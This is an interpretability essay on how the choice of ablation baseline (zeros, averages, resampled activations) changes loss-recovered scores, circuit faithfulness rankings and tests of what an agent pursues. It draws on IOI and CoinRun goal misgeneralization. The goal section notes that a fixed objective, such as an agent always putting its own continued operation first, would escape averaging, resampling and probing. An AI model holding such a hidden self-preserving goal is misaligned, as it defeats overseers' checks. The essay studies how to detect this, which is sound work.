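Where ablation does little harm, a reconstruction can easily do worse than the floor and so score below 0%. At MLP layer 13 in Gemma-7B, a reconstruction that added just 0.05 to the loss would score −11% with a zero-ablation floor. In the example with two answers, changing the floor from shuffled labels to the uninformed guess would lower a fully resampled model's score from 0% to −87%.

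A score exceeds 100% when the spliced model has a lower loss than the original. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that one standard autoencoder scored 121% at the attention output of layer 27. It averaged 0.0 active features after rounding, so it output little more than a constant. They explain that their text differed from Gemma's pretraining data, and that replacing this attention output with its average lowered the loss on their text.

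Switching to a mean floor would make the result even stranger. Mean ablation would probably give a loss close to the autoencoder's 2.43, which is below the original loss of 2.54. The formula's denominator would then be negative, and a reconstruction that raised the loss to 0.11 above the original would score about 200%. A percentage means little at a site like this, whichever floor the researchers choose.

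Redwood Research uses its own percentages to help compare losses and attaches little meaning to them as fractions. That seems the right way to treat loss recovered in general. A score of 90% doesn't mean that an autoencoder has captured 90% of the features, or that the model retains 90% of its abilities.

### Added loss and KL divergence

Reporting the added loss directly requires no floor. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a modified method that handles the activations' largest direction of variation separately reduced the added loss in Qwen-2.5-7B by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065. With a uniform-guess floor, that improvement would raise the score only from 98.8% to 99.3%.

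The added loss is harder to compare between models. Standard autoencoders added about 0.08 nats in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, but the two models tokenize text differently and had original losses of 3.96 and 2.88, respectively. The same increase probably represents more lost training compute in Gemma, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute as the loss falls.

Added loss can also miss changes in what the model predicts. Suppose two continuations are equally common, and the original model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the spliced model reverses these to 20% and 80%, the average loss stays at 0.92. The added loss is then zero, and loss recovered is 100% for any floor with a higher loss than the original model.

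KL divergence would show the change because it compares the spliced model's predictions with the original model's rather than with the text. It is 0.83 in this example, and it would also have been positive for the attention autoencoder that scored 121%, since the lower loss showed that the predictions had changed. KL divergence is the better measure of how closely an explanation reproduces a model, including its mistakes, while added loss is more useful for judging how well the spliced model still predicts text.

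Like recovery scores, both are averages and can hide rare failures. An added loss of 0.1 nats could mean that every prediction got slightly worse, or that 1% of them got worse by 10 nats while the rest stayed the same. Reporting the distribution of added loss across tokens would distinguish these cases.

Low values also don't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders in which either the encoder, which computes how active each feature is, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions, was frozen at random values. They did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on cross-entropy and KL divergence. A version whose decoder could move only a limited distance from its random starting point came close to standard trained autoencoders and sometimes beat them. Researchers could use a partly random autoencoder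 as the floor, so that the score measures how much learning the features improved the model's predictions.

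## Checking how far a circuit's score and rank depend on the baseline

Researchers have no standard baseline for testing circuits. In 2026, Arora and colleagues used averages as replacement values, *Sparse Transformer* used zeros, and *Circuit Condensation* used activations from corrupted prompts. Each choice can suit the model being tested. In *Sparse Transformer*, for example, only 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active on any token, so a neuron's value is usually zero anyway. But readers can't tell whether a circuit that scores 0.95 in one of these papers is better than one that scores 0.90 in another.

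Researchers can measure how much the baseline affects their own circuit's score by holding the circuit fixed, changing one choice at a time and reporting all the resulting scores. Arora and colleagues do part of this by including results with zeros as the baseline in an appendix. The check shows how far the score would move if someone else had run the experiment with different choices, but not which baseline is right.

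A change of baseline can move the scores of two circuits without changing which one scores higher. Suppose a researcher scores circuits A and B in three ways:

| Replacement value | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 90% | 80% |
| Resampled activations | 70% | 60% |
| Zeros | 40% | 55% |

Switching from averages to resampled activations lowers both circuits' scores by 20 points and leaves A ahead, but switching to zeros puts B ahead. A change in rank is a more serious problem than a change in score for automated searches, because they keep whichever circuit scores higher.

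### Re-testing the IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues carried out a broad version of this check, varying more choices than Zhang and Nanda had in their earlier comparison of corruption methods and metrics. They list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- the size of the units into which the researcher divides the model
- whether to replace a unit's whole output or only one of its connections
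- the replacement value
- the token positions at which to ablate
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues' main test case was the IOI circuit, which had a published score of 87%. The original experiment replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with averages and kept each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit needed it. They varied these choices and some details of the calculation.

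| Change to the experiment | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Resampled activations instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablating connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Averaging activations over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Averaging each prompt's percentage, instead of taking a percentage of the averages | Substantially higher |

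Some settings gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The drop under resampling was statistically significant for ablations of whole components but not of connections.

Ablating connections removes more of the network than ablating whole heads, but it can raise the score if a removed connection was reducing the logit difference. Two heads can both belong to a circuit while a connection between them does not, and only an experiment on connections removes it. Suppose two heads would each contribute 2 to the logit difference, but a connection outside the circuit lets one of them reduce the other's contribution to 1. The full model and the circuit tested by whole heads both have a logit difference of 3, so the score is 100%. Ablating the connection raises the circuit's logit difference to 4, so the score becomes 133%.

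Something like this may have happened with IOI. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections and token positions, so an experiment that specifies both is the closest test of their hypothesis. That experiment gave a median score well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues found concerning. If Wang and colleagues had seen that number instead of 87%, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different connections.

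### Details that look like bookkeeping

The size of the reference set matters because an average over only a few prompts still contains some of what is particular to those prompts. For a component whose activation has variance v, replacing it with an average over n randomly drawn prompts gives an expected squared error of:

**error = v × (1 + 1/n)**

With n = 1, this error is 2v, the same as for resample ablation. With seven prompts, about the number per sentence template in the original IOI experiment, it is 1.14v, and with 100 it is 1.01v. Resample ablation and mean ablation are two ends of one scale, at least for this measure of error. The formula doesn't apply directly to logit differences, but it may explain why the IOI score rose both when Miller and colleagues enlarged the reference set and when they used averages instead of resampled activations.

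The order of averaging is easier to overlook because it doesn't change the network. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2.

- Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%.
- Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

The second calculation gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the full model scores the right name only slightly above the wrong one. The original study averaged first, so it reported the lower of the two scores.

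The mix of test prompts also affected the result. The circuit consistently scored higher when the repeated name was the first of the two names (as in "John and Mary ... John") than when it was the second. Even with everything else fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report worst-case performance as well as the average. A circuit that scores 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest would average 100% without matching the model on any of them.

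### Two more circuits

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with the Python docstring circuit. When they ablated connections, the circuit did much better with averages than with resampled activations. The original researchers had resampled the outputs of whole heads. They might have trusted the circuit significantly less if they had resampled connections instead, and more if they had replaced connections with averages.

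So the effect of ablating connections depended on the replacement value, and changing one choice at a time can miss this. Testing every combination would catch it, but five choices with two options each give 32 combinations, compared with six settings when changing one choice at a time. A reasonable compromise would be to test each replacement value with both connections and whole components, and to vary the other choices separately.

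The circuit for recalling an athlete's sport had the largest drop, to 0% under resampling. But Miller and colleagues note that its developers meant it only to show where the model recalls the fact.

Some of the choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating connections if the circuit is described in terms of connections, and testing token positions if the circuit specifies them. For the other choices, they think there is often no clearly correct method. In the X-Proportion case, even complete knowledge of the program did not determine which replacement value to use. When several settings fit the claim equally well, the spread between their scores seems to be a fair measure of the score's uncertainty.

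### A conclusion that held up

A change of baseline can also leave the main findings intact. Li and Subramani first used zeros to test whether circuits were necessary for their tasks and specific to them, then repeated the tests with averages. Their necessity score is the difference in lost accuracy between ablating a circuit and ablating a random set of components of the same size and type, as a share of the model's original accuracy. Their specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate other tasks' circuits.

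They found the circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to estimate how much each component matters. The table averages the results over five models and six tasks.

| Circuits | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, averages | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
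| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Whether ablation uses zeros or averages, circuits made of neurons are far more specific than circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. The necessity of these larger units depends much more on the search method than on the replacement value.

The agreement is looser for individual models. For neuron circuits found with RelP in Llama-3.2-3B, the specificity gap rose from 17.5 points with zeros to 26.4 with averages, while necessity fell from 0.48 to 0.39. Anyone who needed an accurate figure for that model would have to choose a baseline and justify the choice.

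The experiment's design probably helped. The necessity score subtracts the damage from ablating random components in the same way, which should remove some of the harm that a replacement value does to any part of the network. The search methods also compared clean inputs with corrupted ones, so they hadn't tuned the circuits to zeros or averages. But Li and Subramani didn't repeat the tests with resampled activations, which made the largest difference in several other experiments described here.

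### One attention head, two answers

The choice of baseline can completely change a claim about a single component. In one small experiment, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase appears for the second time. To see which attention head drives the feature, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences that each repeated a token.

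| Ablated head | Change in the feature, zeros | Change in the feature, averages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 seems to drive the feature under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, however, ablating head 3 slightly strengthens the feature, and no head in the layer seems to drive it.

The obvious explanation is that zeroing a head pushes the model off-distribution. Head 3 might also supply a roughly constant signal that the feature needs, like the massive activations described earlier. In that case, both results could be right.

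The averages may also have hidden a real contribution from head 3. They came from the same sequences, all of which contained a repeated token. If head 3 signals that a repetition has occurred, its average output could still contain some of that signal. Averaging over sequences without repetition would test this better.

The two methods did agree in another case, where ablating head 6 reduced a feature for repeated or parallel phrasing by about 30% with either replacement value. The evidence comes from one layer of one model and doesn't include a test of resampling, so it can't show how often the methods conflict. But comparing them took little effort and would have stopped the researcher from reporting a simple circuit of one head and one feature.

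### When the score prefers the worse circuit

The baseline can also change how a circuit compares with its alternatives. For example, Li and Janson's manually found circuits were close to the best for their size only under optimal ablation. But we can't tell from a difference between rankings which ranking is wrong. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by comparing faithfulness scores with a separate test of behaviour.

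They used four tasks in trained language models: IOI, greater-than, Python docstrings and predicting the letters of an acronym. They also used ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small artificial models with known circuits. The procedure was:

1. Start with a reference circuit, either published or known, and make altered copies. Each copy loses some of the circuit's components and gains the same number from outside, so all the circuits are the same size. The changes range from one component to 75% of the circuit.
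2. Score every circuit on 100 validation prompts under resample, mean or zero ablation. The main score is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.
3. On 100 new prompts, measure how often each circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, including when the model is wrong. For greater-than, measure how often the circuit gives a later year instead. This held-out test always uses resampling.
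4. Compare the circuits in pairs. If the validation score prefers the circuit that does worse on the held-out test, count the pair as misranked.

For IOI and greater-than, there were 180 altered copies, which form 16,110 pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that each method misranked.

| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
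| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On greater-than, the score with zeros was no better than choosing at random, which would misrank about half the pairs. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit ranked higher did 25.5 percentage points worse on the held-out test, on average.

The published greater-than circuit gave a later year 99.7% of the time. Copies with half of its connections replaced did so 56% of the time on average, yet the copy ranked above the published circuit under zero ablation in 26 of 30 comparisons.

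### Zeros are not always worse than averages

On IOI, the mean baseline gave the wrong ranking in 33.9% of comparisons between the published circuit and an altered copy, against 3.9% for the zero baseline.

Most of the errors with averages involved moderately damaged copies. Averages misranked 2 of 30 pairs when the copy differed by a single connection, 25 of 30 when 5% of the connections differed, and none when half of them did. The copies with 5% replaced agreed with the model on 94.7% of held-out answers, compared with 99.0% for the published circuit. A researcher using averages might well have chosen one of these copies over the original.

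This result depends heavily on the metric, though. Geng and colleagues also scored the same circuits by logit difference and by the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. These are the shares of IOI pairs, each made up of the published circuit and a copy, that each combination misranked:

| Metric | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
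| Logit difference | 2.2% | 5.0% | 78.9% |
| Probability difference | 2.2% | 3.9% | 79.4% |

With logit difference, zero ablation goes from the best of the three methods to by far the worst. One reason may be that a circuit scores better on the two difference metrics the more strongly it favours the right answer, even beyond the full model, whereas any departure from the full model's predictions worsens its KL divergence. Researchers can't establish that a replacement value ranks circuits well without saying which metric they used.

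Changing the metric did not solve the problem either. Across all pairs of copies and all three ablation methods, the three metrics all ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons on the language-model tasks. In 2,378 of those cases, the higher-ranked circuit was at least 5 points worse.

### Circuits from search algorithms

Researchers would rarely have to choose between randomly altered copies of a circuit, so Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with circuits from four search algorithms: ACDC, EAP-IG, EAP (a simpler version of EAP-IG) and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. They ran each algorithm 30 times per task and compared circuits from the same algorithm with each other.

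On the language-model tasks, resampling misranked between 13.2% of pairs (for Edge-SP) and 24.4% (for EAP-IG). Over all pairs, the average misranking rate was 18.0% with resampling, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation.

These rates are higher than for the altered copies, but most of the pairs misranked under resampling differed little on the held-out test. The median difference was only 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when they counted misranked pairs, and some of these small differences could easily have been reversed with different prompts. Only 36 of 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more.

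KL divergence and agreement on the top answer also measure different things. A tiny change in a prediction can flip the top answer when two words are almost equally likely, while a much larger change elsewhere may leave it the same. We should therefore expect the two metrics to disagree about circuits that are almost equally good.

Under zero ablation, 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs (23%) differed by at least 5 points, compared with 4% under resampling. The evidence that a faithfulness score can seriously mislead a search is therefore much stronger for zero ablation. The resampling results mostly suggest that researchers shouldn't give much weight to small differences between the circuits an algorithm returns.

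### The held-out test also uses resampling

Geng and colleagues judge every method by a held-out test that uses resampling. This favors validation scores that also use resampling, because they measure circuits under the same conditions as the test. If the test had used averages, averages might have looked better and resampling worse. The low misranking rates for resampling are therefore weak evidence that it is the best of the three methods.

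The objection explains less about the mistakes that occur with resampling. In these cases, the validation score and the held-out test use the same kind of ablation, so a change of baseline can't be the cause. The mistakes must come from differences between the metrics and between the prompts.

Geng and colleagues defend the test by pointing out that good circuits do well on it. The published IOI circuit agrees with the model on 99% of answers, the known InterpBench circuits on 97.3–100%, and agreement generally falls as they replace more of a circuit. This evidence supports the test for most tasks but is less convincing for docstrings, where the published circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of answers.

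Judging the methods on the InterpBench models relies less on the held-out test, because those models' circuits are known independently. Every known circuit agrees with its model on more than 97% of answers, so an altered copy whose agreement differs by 5 points or more must be worse. The scores ranked such a copy above the true circuit in 364 of 1,769 comparisons with zeros, one with averages and none with resampling.

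That is good evidence against using zeros to rank circuits in those models, but it gives little reason to prefer resampling to averages. The argument still depends partly on resampling, because the held-out test determines which copies count as clearly worse.

Running the held-out test under all three methods would be a stronger design. If one circuit reproduced the model's answers better in all three tests and a score still ranked the other higher, the choice of test could not explain the mistake.

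### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many of the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The replacement values feed into the circuit's own components, so a circuit may score higher because it still works well with those values as input.

Suppose circuit A contains a head that works only when it receives a steady signal of 5 from outside the circuit. Circuit B does the task less accurately but doesn't need the signal. Mean ablation preserves the signal, so A scores higher than B, but zero ablation removes it, so A fails and B scores higher, even though neither circuit has changed.

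Resampling can cause the same problem in a less obvious way. An activation may be normal for the prompt it came from but still disrupt a component processing a different prompt.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs of the search algorithms' circuits that the score misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts, and whose two circuits differed by at least 0.5 points on the held-out test. They left the circuits unchanged, restored the intact model's activations on some of the connections outside them, and rescored both circuits in each pair.

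They grouped the connections by the component that receives them and chose groups at random, making ten selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a success only if it made the better circuit rank higher by score on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts.

At least one selection succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. The median successful selection of that size restored 17 connections, all leading to a single component.

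The experiment shows that the replaced activations can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is less clear that they caused the original mistakes, because each pair had up to 50 chances to change order. If an arbitrary change to the activations had a 10% chance of reversing a ranking, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, but the calculation shows why 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Checking the result on new prompts doesn't remove this concern, because a change that reverses the order on one set of prompts will often do so on another.

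Geng and colleagues did not run the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly, as a control. If restoring activations reversed nearly all of those pairs too, the result would show only that the rankings are fragile. If it reversed few of them, the case for context distortion would be much stronger. They also did not run matched random controls or test whether the location of the restored connections mattered.

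They also warn against using restoration as a new faithfulness score, because the restored activations may give a circuit information it could not compute itself. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

### Reporting several baselines

Checking several baselines is most useful if researchers choose the main one based on what they want to claim, before they see the scores. Otherwise, they could run them all and present the most flattering one as the standard. The other scores belong next to the main result, with the reference set, metric and order of averaging stated for each.

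For each baseline, researchers should also report the raw performance of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model, which serves as the score's floor. Readers can then see whether a percentage changed because the circuit did better or because the floor changed, and can recalculate the score with a different floor.

A comparison with random circuits of the same size helps to show whether a drop in the score is bad news. Suppose the results are:

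| Replacement value | Proposed circuit | Random circuits of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 90% | 60% |
| Resampled activations | 70% | 10% |

The circuit's score falls 20 points under resampling, but its lead over random circuits grows from 30 to 60 points. Resampling is the harder test here and gives better evidence that the researchers chose the right components.

Researchers choosing between circuits should estimate how much the difference between the circuits' scores varies across prompts and sets of replacement activations. If redrawing the prompts or the activations changes which circuit wins, it makes sense to report a tie, which would be more accurate than declaring a winner based on two answers out of 300.

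Disagreement between baselines can suggest what to test next. If a component matters with zeros but not with averages, the researcher could measure how much its activation varies to check whether it supplies a constant. If a circuit does well with averages but badly under resampling, the researcher could check whether the wrong answers match the prompts that supplied the replacements, as they would in the sports example. If they don't match, missing components or disrupted inputs become more likely explanations.

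## Choosing a baseline for a claim about what an agent pursues

Researchers also use ablation to test claims about goals. They usually study an agent, a system that chooses a series of actions, such as a network that plays a game or a language model that uses tools. The claim that an agent is pursuing a coin is broader than the claim that a circuit picks the right name, and a baseline that suits the narrower claim can hide an error in the broader one.

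*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how such an error can arise. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and continued competently to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour one over the other.

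### Four claims about a goal

"This agent is pursuing the coin" can mean any of four things:

1. A component encodes the goal. Its activation depends on what or where the goal is.
2. The agent uses that component. Changing the activation changes what the agent does.
3. The component suffices to direct behaviour. Giving it a new goal makes the agent pursue that goal.
4. No other objective contributes to what the agent does.

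*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information a network represents from the information it uses. It also distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Splitting a claim about goals into these four parts and matching each to a test is an inference from that paper and the ablation research, not an established procedure.

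The first claim needs no ablation. Researchers can change the goal in the input, hold everything else fixed and check whether a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) can tell the goals apart. But a successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching some activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

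*STAGE* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. Researchers could read information about the target from the model's hidden states. Yet in 100 examples that swapped the target, patching one layer moved the model's action towards the action for the new target only 37% of the time. This was a preliminary check, so it doesn't prove that the model ignores the information.

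Researchers can test whether an agent uses a goal signal by replacing it with the signal for a different goal. This seems more reliable than trying to erase the signal. Canby et al. found in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* that interventions meant to erase a property from a language model were far less complete than interventions that changed its value. An agent that behaves the same after an attempted erasure may therefore still have the goal signal.

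The third claim calls for a transplant, in which the agent receives a goal signal from elsewhere and must act on it. A component can pass this test even if the agent doesn't need that component. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model that works through a list of sub-tasks. When they stopped about 93% of the attention heads in its upper layers from reading the description of the next sub-task, the remaining 122 heads largely preserved performance. But stopping only those 122 heads from reading it also left performance largely intact. Performance fell sharply only when they did the same to a broader set of 250 heads.

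The fourth claim is the hardest to test because it concerns everything else in the network. Researchers can ablate the components that carry the goal and check whether any purposeful behaviour remains, but they also have to find the backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched for backup heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and scored each search from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Ablating heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. Ablating heads jointly scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four replacement values tested. In this test, the choice of which heads to ablate together mattered more than the replacement value.

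### An agent that seems to follow a coin

Suppose an agent's preference for going right over left is 3 + s, where 3 is a fixed drive to go right and s is the coin signal. The signal is +1 when the coin lies to the right and −1 when it lies to the left, and the two cases are equally common. The agent goes right whenever the total is positive. The total is always 4 or 2, so the agent always goes right.

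A researcher proposes that the agent follows the coin, and tests this by keeping s and ablating everything else.

| Experiment | Preference, coin on the right | Preference, coin on the left | Actions that match the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Keep the coin signal, replace the rest with averages or resampled values | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Keep the coin signal, replace the rest with zeros | 1 | −1 | 50% |
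| Replace the coin signal with its average or zero | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Replace the coin signal with the opposite one | 2 | 4 | 100% |

The drive is 3 on every input, so replacing it with an average or a resampled value leaves it at 3, and the explanation matches every action. Replacing it with zero removes the drive. The resulting agent actually follows the coin, so it matches the original only half the time.

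The researcher can expose the error without using zeros by ablating the coin signal instead. This changes none of the agent's actions, so the coin can't be determining them. Watching the agent would also work, because it goes right even when the coin is on the left. The first test doesn't reveal the error because it only compares the ablated agent with the original, without measuring whether either of them goes to the coin.

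The coin signal satisfies the first claim perfectly and fails the third and fourth. Whether the agent "uses" it depends on the measure, because reversing the signal changes the preference by 2 but never changes the action. Suppose the agent instead sampled its action with probabilities set by its preference, as a language model's logits set the probabilities of words. It would go right 98% of the time with the coin on the right and 88% with the coin on the left, so the coin would have a small influence.

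A normalised score can reverse the ranking of explanations. The next table compares the coin explanation with a rival, "it always goes right", which keeps the 3 and ablates s. The scores are based on the mean squared error in the preference.

| Explanation | Averages or resampled values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the coin | 100% | 10% |
| It always goes right | 0% | 90% |

Under mean ablation, the rival explanation scores 0% even though it predicts every action. Replacing everything with its average leaves the fixed drive of 3 in place, so the baseline already includes that drive and the explanation gets no credit for it.

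If the baseline is averages, a score based on matched actions would be undefined, because the fully ablated agent matches every action and the denominator is zero. If the coin is always on the right, as in the CoinRun training levels, the score based on squared error is undefined too. Nothing varies, so each average equals the value it replaces and the formula gives 0/0. Using zeros would still give scores of 44% for the coin and 94% for the drive, but these reflect only the relative sizes of the two contributions, since both point right and either one alone would produce every action.

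### Fixed objectives are invisible to averages and resampling

The same problem would affect any objective that stays constant across the reference set. Redwood Research designed resampling to test whether a behaviour depends on information about the particular input, and a fixed objective carries no such information. Patching between paired inputs has the same limit, because it can't find components that respond the same way to both, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. A probe can't find a fixed objective either, because probes work by telling different values apart and a fixed objective has only one.

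This is a serious gap in a test of what an agent pursues, because an agent that always put its own continued operation first would keep that objective under all these methods.

A wider reference set can reveal some of these objectives. Suppose the CoinRun agent is heading for the wall at the end of the level. Adding levels with the wall on the left would make the objective vary, so resampling could disrupt it. However, further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". An unconditional push to the right is the same on every level, so adding levels would not expose it.

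Closely matched pairs make the problem worse because they have more in common. In early experiments, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found it substantially easier to get good scores with activation patching than with averages over the training text, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying and much less complete. Those experiments used language tasks, but the same pattern seems likely for goals.

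### Zeros can remove skills as well as objectives

Zeros remove a fixed objective, but they also remove any constants that the agent's skills depend on. Suppose a second agent has a preference of 3 × s. It follows the coin, and the 3 is a constant signal that a later layer requires. Replacing the 3 with zero makes the preference 0, so the agent can't choose a direction. The coin explanation fails the test with zeros, as it did for the first agent, even though it is right about the second agent's objective.

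The agent's behaviour after the ablation helps to distinguish these cases. The first agent competently follows the coin once the 3 has gone, while the second is lost. Langosco and colleagues made a similar distinction in their behavioural tests, counting an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of capability and one that missed the coin but reached the end as a failure of goal. Researchers could score ablated agents in the same way, though this would not settle every case, because an ablation can remove an objective and a skill together.

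Collapse also depends on how the experimenter divides up the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found near-total collapse in larger language models when zeros replaced individual connections. When zeros replaced the outputs of whole components in the same models, circuits retained 35–90% accuracy. It would be odd to conclude that the model had an objective in one experiment but not in the other.

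Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, while permanently damaging it caused only temporary problems. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so the immediate disruption was poor evidence of what the silenced region did.

A zero baseline can also be too lenient. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified the parts of a transformer behind a particular prediction, then kept only those parts. Replacing the rest with zeros preserved the prediction in 33% of cases, while replacing it with resampled activations preserved it in 3%. The proposed explanation is that most of what a model computes at a position works against the predicted token, so replacing it with zeros removes that effect.

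The same thing happens in the coin example, where removing the 3 leaves the coin signal without a stronger competing signal. The original agent reaches the coin half the time and the ablated agent reaches it every time, so a researcher who counts coins instead of matched actions gets a score of 200%. Researchers should therefore judge a goal explanation mainly by whether it reproduces what the agent does, including its failures to reach the supposed goal.

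*Through the Looking Glass* also ran the reverse test, removing the identified parts and keeping the rest. The results for the three replacement values were then within seven points of each other. For an agent, the result of ablating a small set of goal components will probably depend less on the baseline than the result of ablating everything else.

### Averages can create a goal, and resampling can replace one

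The average of two goals may also be a goal. Suppose an agent stands on square 4 of a corridor, and a coin is on square 2 or square 8 equally often. If one activation encodes the coin's position as a number, its average is 5, so mean ablation makes the agent step right to an empty square and stop there. A researcher might mistake this for a hidden preference for the middle of the corridor.

The effect of averaging activations depends on how the network encodes position. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that looks for cheese in mazes and has channels that mark the cheese's position on a grid. Averaging such a channel over two cheese positions would give two weaker marks, and the agent might head for either position or neither.

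Resampling avoids blended goals but gives the agent another situation's goal. For example, an agent whose preference is just s always follows the coin. If the replacement comes from a random situation, the agent goes the wrong way half the time. If it comes from a situation with the coin on the other side, the agent always does. The agent is still as purposeful as before, so a match rate of 0% shows that the signal directs the agent but doesn't show what the agent would do without a goal.

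Activations from a situation with no coin are better suited to that question. Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, and the agent often behaved as if it could not see the cheese. An agent treated this way may pursue another objective instead, which would be useful evidence about the fourth claim.

### An objective that is rarely active

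Suppose an agent follows the coin in 99% of states and pursues something else in the remaining 1%. An explanation that omits the second objective still matches at least 99% of the agent's actions, so the omission lowers the completeness score by about one point at most. Most published circuits miss a perfect score by more than that for other reasons.

A test on 100 randomly chosen states would miss the rare ones entirely 37% of the time. But if the agent takes 100 steps in each episode and the rare states occur independently, 63% of episodes will contain at least one. The second objective could therefore matter a lot to anyone who relies on the agent and still barely affect its score.

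Rare situations can also shape what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in 2% of training levels made agents much better at pursuing it elsewhere. In ordinary levels the coin is at the end, so an agent that learned to pursue the coin could look almost the same as one that learned to go right.

The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* warns that "an interpretation is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". Two mechanisms can behave identically on every test input and very differently elsewhere. The post also gives examples of false explanations that pass because their errors cancel out across inputs. Commenters suggest an adversarial test instead, though one notes that the worst score may be less informative about how wrong an explanation is, which is a good reason to report the average as well.

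### Pairs that change only the goal

These problems suggest a design for testing claims about goals. Researchers have already used several parts of it, but the combination is an inference from the evidence above.

Choosing a baseline for a claim about what an agent pursues begins with pairs of situations that have different goals but the same layout and demand the same skills. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for a language model that moves through a grid. They moved the goal square in some pairs and the agent's starting position in others. They kept a pair only if no action was optimal in both versions and the agent chose an optimal action in each version before they patched anything.

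The second condition keeps researchers from mistaking a lack of skill for the lack of a goal, but it can also discard the most useful evidence. The agent with a preference of 3 + s goes the wrong way whenever the coin is on the left, so it would fail the check on every pair and leave nothing to patch. Researchers should report how many pairs they discarded and what the agent did in them, since consistent failures may be due to another objective.

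The next step is to replace the supposed goal signal in two ways. Different-goal resampling replaces the component's activation with one from a situation where the goal has changed. Same-goal resampling uses an activation from a situation with the same goal but a different layout. If the component carries only the goal, same-goal resampling should make no difference.

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, uses a general form of this control. It replaces the activations that are unimportant under an explanation, and it also replaces the important ones with values from other inputs for which the component should compute the same thing.

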